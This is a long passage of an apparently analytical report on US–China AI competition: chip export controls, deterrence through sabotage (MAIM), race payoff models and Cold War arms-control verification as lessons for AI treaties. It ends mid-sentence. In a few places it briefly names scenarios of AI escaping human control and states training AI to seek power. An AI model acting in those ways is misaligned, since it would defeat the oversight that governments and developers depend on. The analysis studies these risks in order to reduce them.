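Job loss is the most familiar danger. Workers who lose their jobs to AI may find new ones, as most did after earlier waves of automation, but wages can stagnate for decades in the meantime. Economists call such a period an "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of British workers during the Industrial Revolution. Large, sudden job losses could also lead to unrest.

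*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower and deeper change. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of this work, people lose that leverage, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

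A government funded by oil revenue depends less on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Paying citizens an income from those taxes would relieve poverty, but it would also make them depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Shared knowledge could weaken at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce propaganda too convincing, and content too addictive, for people to learn to resist in time. Citizens who cannot agree on what is happening will find it harder to object together. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call effects like these "risk factors" because they make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle, even though they may not be catastrophes themselves.

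Rivalry speeds up the shift of government work from people to AI. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state that keeps people in charge of its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI, so each state has a reason to hand over more than its citizens would like.

Kulveit and colleagues' theory is mostly untested, but they propose measures that could test it, such as the share of income that goes to workers and the share of major company decisions that AI makes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human power declines. A country with a failing economy and government might be unable to keep building data centres, so the process could stall.

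### Who bears the damage

A government has more reason to prevent damage if its own country will suffer it.

| Possible damage | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Workers lose jobs | Mostly in the country that adopts AI, though foreign suppliers can lose work too |
| Citizens lose influence over their government | At home at first, then abroad if rivals feel they have to copy the change |
| AI-made propaganda and fakes | At home and abroad |
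| AI agents attack computers or escape control | Anywhere with an internet connection |

Suppose a state gains *w* by racing and causes total damage *d*. If it bears all the damage itself, it should hold back when *d* exceeds *w*, even without a treaty. With a gain of 10 and damage of 15, racing would leave it 5 points worse off.

Suppose instead that a state suffers only a third of the damage from its racing and a rival suffers the rest. The state gains 10 and loses 5, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, each gains 10, loses 5 from its own racing and loses 10 from the other's. Both end up 5 points worse off than if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although the gain and the total damage from racing are the same as before.

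Governments are also likely to spend too little on preventing human extinction because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations, according to a lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026).

Damage at home does not always restrain a state either, because the gain *w* includes whatever the state avoids losing to its rival. If the state would lose another 8 points by falling behind, racing is worth 18, which is more than the damage of 15. The state then races even though it bears all the damage itself.

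Rulers may also weigh the damage differently from their citizens. A government that fears losing power to angry workers may take job losses very seriously. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could help police predict and suppress protests. A government that felt safe from unrest would have less reason to prevent the hardship that causes it.

### What governments have done about jobs

If governments take more care over damage at home, we would expect them to act on jobs without waiting for an agreement with their rivals. China did so on 23 October 2026, when the General Office of the State Council, which coordinates the work of China's government, published guidelines on AI and employment, with 18 tasks in six areas. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the guidelines give priority to AI in dangerous work and in industries that are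 short of labour, but that officials are to manage the scope, pace and intensity of its use in industries that employ many people.

*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that officials also have to assess the risk to jobs before they approve AI projects with a large impact. The government urges companies to warn workers in advance and help them move to other work. In April, Chinese courts had ruled that companies cannot dismiss workers simply to replace them with AI. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) adds that the government wants an early-warning system for job losses.

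China's compulsory tests for forbidden political content fit the same pattern. Unrest would directly harm the Communist Party, so it accepts the burden of these tests regardless of what American companies do.

However, the job guidelines slow the use of AI in some workplaces, not the development of more capable models. In them, Beijing also tells officials to press ahead with the AI Plus strategy. The guidelines are only weeks old, and much of their language encourages companies rather than compelling them. They show that Beijing worries about jobs, but they don't yet show that it will give up much growth to protect them.

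The United States has mostly tried to help workers adapt. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on employment and to fund retraining for people who lose their jobs. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Neither measure would slow the technology. The administration may expect the damage to be small, or it may think falling behind China would be worse. Its actions fit both explanations.

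Europe is a partial counterexample. A biased hiring system used in Europe harms almost only Europeans, so the EU should have a strong reason to prevent that harm even without other countries' agreement. It passed rules for such systems but then postponed them, citing competitiveness. Fear of economic decline can therefore outweigh concern about harm at home, at least when the harm is moderate and spread over many people.

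The evidence linking either kind of decline to frontier AI is still limited. Governments have acted on jobs and political stability mainly by regulating how people use AI. No government has publicly delayed a frontier model to protect employment.

### Can slow growth be dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a different reason to hurry. They argue that slow progress can leave humanity in danger for longer. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already threaten it. That danger would never end if progress stopped, but future technology may provide better protection.

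Suppose existing technology carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year until better technology removes it. If that takes 50 years, the chance of surviving the whole period is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that poor societies accept dangerous technology because they value the extra income it brings. As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk from technology may therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries. On this view, a long economic decline would itself be dangerous, because it would delay the time when a society is willing to pay for safety.

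Faster progress can have only a small effect on humanity's chance of long-term survival. In one simulation, that chance is about 65 percent, and jumping ahead by ten years of progress adds 0.7 percentage points.

The argument works best for dangers from existing technology and is weaker for dangers from developing new technology. Doubling the speed of development halves the time it takes. If it also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly risk, because researchers have less time to learn from each step, the total risk doubles. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their concession that the best rate can still have a limit when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

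Both delaying and hurrying AI development carry dangers. Anyone can already download open-weight models that write working attacks on web browsers. Freezing AI development now would leave those models in circulation and delay better defences. But the main fear about superintelligence is that developers will build it before they can control it, and hurrying makes that more likely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also mostly discuss faster progress in all technologies at once. An AI race speeds up one technology and may leave safety research behind. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures advance at a fixed pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Pacing slows AI, which may let safety research keep up, and leaves the rest of the economy free to grow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulating risky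 technology, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

They also assume that a single planner chooses the best safety policy for everyone, but rival governments have no such planner. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could keep societies from spending more on safety as they grow richer. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 version, argued that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. The *D*/*e* rule from the race models supports this objection, because it does not include wealth.

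## Does a lead or a threat make development safer?

If fear of conquest can make even a rich country careless, a country too strong to fear its rivals might take more care. It could get far enough ahead to have time for safety work, or it could threaten to disable any rival project that becomes dangerous. The United States has tried to keep a lead since 2022, mainly by limiting chip exports, while deterrence through the threat of sabotage is still a proposal.

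### Time to spend on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI safety researcher at OpenAI, argues in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a large American lead would make development safer. He expects AI to take over AI research and improve so quickly that developers face their hardest safety problems in a short period. He also thinks superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he wants the United States to build it before China does. In his view, a lead of a year or two would let American developers spend extra months on alignment and still come first, while a lead of only a month or two would force them to press on whatever their safety researchers found.

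The *D*/*e* rule supports this argument, because a leader with twice the lead can adopt twice the safety level if enmity stays the same. But extra safety work uses up the lead, so a country that is six months ahead and wants to stay at least three months ahead has three months in total for that work. The current American lead in models is much shorter than Aschenbrenner hopes for.

Racing to build a lead also leaves less time to study each generation of models, as Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI*. Suppose a better generation normally arrives every 12 months. If racing doubles the speed, researchers have only six months with each. Over four generations they lose 24 months of study, far more than they could regain from the present lead.

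People who favour racing reply that safety research depends on capable models. Findings about weak models may not hold for strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research. If so, an extra month of research will be more useful once models are very capable, and it makes sense to delay development then rather than now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but answer that laws, treaties and public debate take time however good the models are.

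### Do leaders slow down?

A lead makes development safer only if the country ahead uses it to slow down. In September 2026, Trump instead cited the American lead as a reason to keep going.

The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent because work on it continued at full speed after the original reason for hurrying had gone. Many scientists joined the American project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States was still at war with Japan, which made it a hard time to stop.

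Companies with a lead have sometimes delayed a release. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an unusually capable text generator for its time, and released it in stages over nine months while researchers studied possible misuse. OpenAI kept developing larger models in the meantime, so the delay did not slow its research. These few cases suggest that a lead helps developers that already want to be careful but seldom makes others more cautious.

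A lead can also disappear before anyone uses it. A rival that steals a model's weights catches up almost at once, if it has the skill and chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which could withstand a top-priority operation by a capable state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner also worries about theft and wants American laboratories to become far more secure. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is cheaper than discovering everything itself.

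### American chip controls

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by limiting what China can buy. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The first broad export controls followed a few weeks later.

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
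| October 2023 | New performance limits that cover more chips |
| December 2024 | Limits on more chipmaking tools and many more Chinese companies |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration abandoned in May |
| April to July 2025 | A ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China, then permission to sell it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 |
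| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad to Chinese companies |

The H200 licences have had less effect than their supporters or critics expected. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

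Beijing is probably the cause, since Chinese companies need more and more compute. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so these chips would have more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to hold them back. Beijing seems to care more about reducing its dependence on American technology, although several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

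Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computers in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries serve Chinese customers, and controls on physical exports did not cover this. One provider, Megaspeed of Singapore, is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself (Newsday, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

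On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but generally exempts American companies there.

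A large amount means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, or 1 percent of Horinger. Training a frontier model usually takes tens of thousands of chips, so the limit would catch any such project. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but chips that aren't closely linked are much less useful for training one large model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

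The rule may be weaker in practice because officials will review applications case by case and can approve them. The politics around it are also mixed. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury secretary had complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the delay may have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China, Newsday reports. He left for Asia the day the rule came out and expected to meet Xi there.

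### China's draft controls

China has also proposed export controls. Its draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider list of 40 that includes solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. Others, such as designs for AI chips with stacked components, would require licences (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)).

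China's draft controls on AI exports have large exemptions. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, technology that companies have already published would not be covered, and future open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said it wanted partly to prevent misuse of AI, such as systems that write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But Kimi and similar models would probably remain free to download, so the draft would do little to stop existing hacking abilities from spreading.

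American controls keep a rival from getting the means to build AI, while the Chinese draft would keep China's own advances from leaving the country. Neither makes domestic developers more careful. The Chinese ministry says its list is routine and targets no country. Global Times, a state newspaper, also quotes a Chinese trade scholar who complains that some countries restrict China's research while forcing it to hand over technology, a complaint that fits a security dilemma.

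### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters of the chip controls can cite America's seven-to-one advantage in compute. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it could get as much compute as it wanted. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, but having several times as many chips would probably make some difference.

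Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks the controls cost too much for what they achieve. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written for The Cairo Review in mid-2025, he puts the damage to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, some of which they would otherwise have spent on research. China has retaliated by limiting exports of critical minerals. He also reports that even Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, now basically accepts that the controls sped up China's development of its own technology.

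His most serious objection is that worldwide safety rules cannot work without China, and that Washington has made Chinese participation harder by treating the country as an enemy to contain. American blacklists have complicated even attendance at research conferences. He also fears for Taiwan, where the most advanced American AI chips are made. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with those chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not.

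Triolo's claim that the controls block cooperation on safety now looks too strong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a way to warn each other of AI incidents while most of the controls were still in force. But Trump's remark about Megaspeed suggests that Washington sees a conflict between enforcing the controls and getting along with China.

The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is more convincing. Beijing is holding back H200s that Washington allowed it to buy, so loosening the controls has not restored its willingness to depend on American chips. This also weakens David Sacks's argument that selling chips to China would keep it from developing its own. Washington has already cut off supplies once, so China has reason to prepare for it to happen again.

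Whether the controls help the United States therefore depends partly on when AI becomes dangerous. They reduce China's compute now but probably give it a stronger chip industry later. If AI becomes dangerous before about 2028, while Huawei is still far behind, the controls will have preserved much of the American lead, though the United States would still have to use the time for safety. If it becomes dangerous in the late 2030s, the lead may be gone and China may no longer need anything that Washington could withhold.

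### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent an AI race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. The three argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than risk the rival's AI dominating it, or escaping control and harming everyone. If all the powers know this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

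"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any state that seeks AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. It argues that MAIM already roughly describes the position of the great powers, because AI projects are easy to disrupt and sabotaging a data centre costs less than outspending its owner. But MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way, because a nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate, whereas a state that wants to stop superintelligence has to act before the project succeeds.

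To do that, it must detect the project in time. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. Spies might learn this, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important projects to become harder to infiltrate, partly because AI can help guard them. They add that AI also advances through better algorithms and chips. If developers can one day train dangerous models across many small sites, there will be no obvious building to watch or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could slow AI development temporarily but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

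States also need to know which projects would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, but it is hard to draw a line there because companies automate research gradually. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up its own development. American companies may therefore already have crossed the line, though Xi still visited the White House later that month. If the line is further ahead, neither government has said where. A clear limit, such as a cap on the chips used for one training run, would be easier to observe but would also forbid some harmless projects.

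The attack has to be strong enough to stop the project but small enough not to start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes escalating options, from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. In one case of covert sabotage, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. It did not cause a war, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

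Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that hackers could reliably do serious, targeted damage to a well-defended AI project. They note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. AI could change this in either direction, since it helps attackers find flaws and defenders repair them. If defenders gain more, states would have only missiles left for attacking a rival's project, and a state might hit the wrong data centre because it had misread the work inside.

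Any attack could escalate, especially between nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and to build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures help only if leaders on both sides believe the threat of attack. A president who thinks warnings about AI are a hoax may not expect anyone to go to war over a data centre, and might order one built that Beijing considers intolerable.

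A race without deterrence could also lead to nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI might help one country find another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second country might then keep them ready to launch at short notice, for fear of losing them in a first strike. Faster military decisions would also leave less time to correct a false alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether racing or deterrence is more likely to end in nuclear war, and they leave open whether governments should adopt deterrence.

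A simple example shows how reliable the threat must be to deter a project. Suppose a rival has to see the project, recognise the danger, dare to attack and succeed, and each step has an 80 percent chance of happening. The chance that the project is stopped is then 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 percent. If the owner values success at 100 and being stopped at −50, going ahead is worth about 0.59 × 100 − 0.41 × 50 = 38.5, so the owner goes ahead. To deter it, the chance of stopping the project has to exceed two thirds, which means each step has to be about 90 percent reliable. A lower chance would deter an owner that also feared losing control of its AI.

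Deterrence and a strategy of staying ahead are hard to combine. As the United States gets further ahead, China has more reason to sabotage American projects, and it can rely less on covert methods as those projects become better protected. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that threats could also lead states to want AI that can outwit rivals and defend itself from sabotage. States may then train AI to seek power, which would make it harder to control. More hopefully, they suggest that mutual threats could slow development long enough to negotiate an agreement.

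### How much is winning worth?

Both strategies rest on the assumption that being first matters enormously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question this in *Against racing to AGI*. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. People who favour racing tend to assume that some level gives whoever reaches it power over everyone at lower levels. Such power may instead require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, in which case a rival at level 29 would be safe. Military power also depends on having many weapons, and AI cannot quickly produce drones and missiles while robots remain limited.

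A sudden burst of AI self-improvement could quickly open a large gap between countries. One reply is that people would also be most likely to lose control of AI during such a burst, and if they did, no country would have the advantage. This argument won't persuade a leader who trusts engineers to keep control.

They summarise their case in four payoff tables. Each row below gives one state's values for the four possible results, and its rival has the same values.

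| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It is left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of people who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a win is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas, and the bottom row is a trust dilemma with the same numbers as the example at the start of this report. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice in the third row, because a state gets 3 whether it races or holds back against a restrained rival. But if the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

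With these numbers, raising the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 changes the best choice, while the dangers of a race and the doubts about winning don't change it by themselves. Part of that increase stands for the benefits of successful cooperation, which rivals find hard to achieve. The smaller the increase, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back. If joint restraint is worth *N* and the other values stay as in the bottom row, a state should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 1/(*N* − 2). That is one third if *N* is 5, one half if it is 4 and two thirds if it is 3.5.

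Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely on the order of the values, not the exact numbers. Changing that order could strengthen their case. They mention that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, but leave this out of their tables. If a joint race were worth −1 instead of 1 in the third row, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. A government with this ranking would not need a lead or a threat to make it careful.

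## What makes rivals keep an agreement on a dangerous technology?

Governments that would hold back only if their rival did the same need an agreement they can rely on. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with nuclear and biological weapons, but still reached several agreements. Some lasted for decades, though the Soviet Union secretly broke one almost from the start.

### Four Cold War agreements

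During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and both governments saw how easily a mistake could start a nuclear war. The introduction to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) lists the dangers as "accident, miscalculation, or surprise attack". Earlier nuclear talks had failed, according to the Stanley Center (2020), because the two sides saw different problems and wanted different things. The United States proposed a direct line in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and they signed the memorandum that June. The line, a telex link according to DW's *Ukraine war*, opened on 30 August.

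The hotline needed no inspectors because each side could see whether the machine worked, and neither gave up a weapon or a secret by installing it. Leaders could lie over the line, as they already could through ambassadors. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft in the Mediterranean were flying to help a damaged ship, not to join the fighting. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a similar arrangement.

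A ban on nuclear tests was much harder to negotiate. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. People around the world feared the fallout, especially after a huge American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The American and Soviet governments also feared that more countries would get the bomb. Washington worried most about China, and Moscow about West Germany.

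In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out which nuclear tests instruments could detect. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could pick up atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But a small underground test could pass for an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. It asked for 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was later willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three at most, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

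In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect without entering each other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal and soon became routine. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and France and China kept testing in the air. Some underground explosions also leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have breached the treaty. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that the superpowers had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to criticise each other publicly for these leaks.

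A less formal promise had already failed. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium ended because both militaries wanted to test and neither government had signed anything that made stopping permanent, not because of secret cheating.

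The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper by banning countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. Both sides knew that an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. The United States, which had given up its germ weapons in 1969, also feared that poorer countries would make them cheaply. But the convention has no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Satellites could not reveal a breach either, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax.

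The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian agency called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began defecting in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States could not prove that it was complying.

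The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles. Soviet ones could hit any city in Western Europe, and American ones in West Germany could reach Soviet command posts within minutes. The launchers were mobile, so satellites could not count them reliably. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the talks of 1980 to 1983, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into factories that made stealth aircraft and radar.

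The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

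The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it withdrew from the treaty, partly because the treaty did not bind China. The breach came after inspections had ended, but inspectors might have missed it anyway, since Russia could have tested the missile at a site they had no right to visit.

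### Seeing too little and seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections may reveal too little to deter cheating. They may also reveal so much about a country's defences that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection avoids both problems.

Suppose, in a simplified version of their model, that a state that cheats has a 20 percent chance of finishing a secret weapon before the next inspection, and that the weapon is worth 30 points to it. Cheating then gains it 6 points on average. Keeping the deal is worth 10 points, which the state loses if it finishes the weapon or if inspectors catch it first. If inspectors catch a fraction *q* of unfinished projects, the chance of losing those 10 points is 0.2 + 0.8*q*. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*q*) reaches 6, so inspectors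 have to catch at least half of these projects. If the chance of finishing the weapon in time is 30 percent, they have to catch about 86 percent.

If inspections that caught more than 60 percent of cheating also showed the other side where to strike, the rivals could still agree on a treaty for the slower weapon, with inspections that catch between 50 and 60 percent, but not for the faster one, even though both sides would gain from it. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could allow full inspection without weakening itself.

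Khrushchev's remark about Soviet weakness fits this argument, as do two cases that Coe and Vaynman examine. In the early 1930s France relied on a British promise to defend it against Germany, and Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because it did not want France to learn how weak they were. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count.

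Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The Iraqi office that hid weapons also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding of weapons without learning how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

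A government that is cheating can also complain about spies, so officials' statements about espionage are imperfect evidence of their motives. The INF talks are better evidence, because the same two governments reached a deal after the inspections changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and wanted better relations with the West, so the new inspections were probably not the only cause.

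Some critics think inspections don't address the main obstacle to agreement. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control with China and Russia is impossible because they want to overturn the existing order while the United States wants to preserve it. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that rivals can make a deal without shared goals or trust if each side can see cheating in time to respond. War on the Rocks notes that countries have agreed on arms control when relations were tense as well as when they were good, which also counts against Trachtenberg's general claim. But he has a point about how long agreements last. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how Russia suspended its part in the checks under New START, another nuclear treaty, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

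### From missiles to models

Judging by these cases, a US-Chinese agreement on AI is most likely to last if both governments fear the same danger, neither can get far by cheating before the other notices, and the checks expose few other secrets. AI is harder to check than missiles but easier than germ weapons. Nobody can tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one by looking at the building, just as nobody could tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant. But the largest training runs need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make, whereas a germ weapon needs only ordinary equipment.

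A limit on military AI could also restrict valuable civilian products. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this dilemma for technologies with both military and civilian uses. A ban on germ weapons could still allow vaccines because their purpose is different, but a company and an army can use the same frontier model.

The 1963 test ban suggests a risk that an AI treaty would limit only the models companies release, which are the easiest to check because anyone can test them. Companies could then keep building more dangerous models for internal use, as the superpowers kept testing underground. Such a treaty could still help against criminals, who mostly use released models. It would do little about loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory, or about a government that wanted to use a secret model itself.

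### What could governments check?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the most thorough study of the problem. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions: developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI in secret, and treaties may have to cover those uses too.

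Under these assumptions, governments could already check whether a partner was misusing chips and money pooled for a joint project. They could not yet check rules about what happens inside each other's data centres, but Harack and colleagues think they could after about five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to check even then, because no army wants a rival to examine its drones.

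The table separates methods that governments or companies could use now from ones that somebody still has to build.

| What to check | Available now | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records and intelligence give rough totals | A registry that follows every advanced chip from the factory |
| Data centres | Satellites show their size, and inspectors could count the chips if both sides let them in | Permanent monitoring by equipment that both sides trust |
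| Training runs | Some leading chips can confirm what code they ran | Trusted devices in every large data centre that record what the chips do |
| Safety tests | Outside evaluators test models that companies give them | Secret tests in a neutral data centre, with proof that the company supplied the real model |
| Models used only inside a company | Interviews with staff, or evaluators who work inside | The same recording devices, which would cover all use and not only training |

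Most of these methods concern chips because chips are physical objects. A developer can copy data and algorithms without leaving a trace, but it can't train or run a large model without hardware. The difficulty is to learn what the hardware did without seeing the company's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a system that works roughly as follows:

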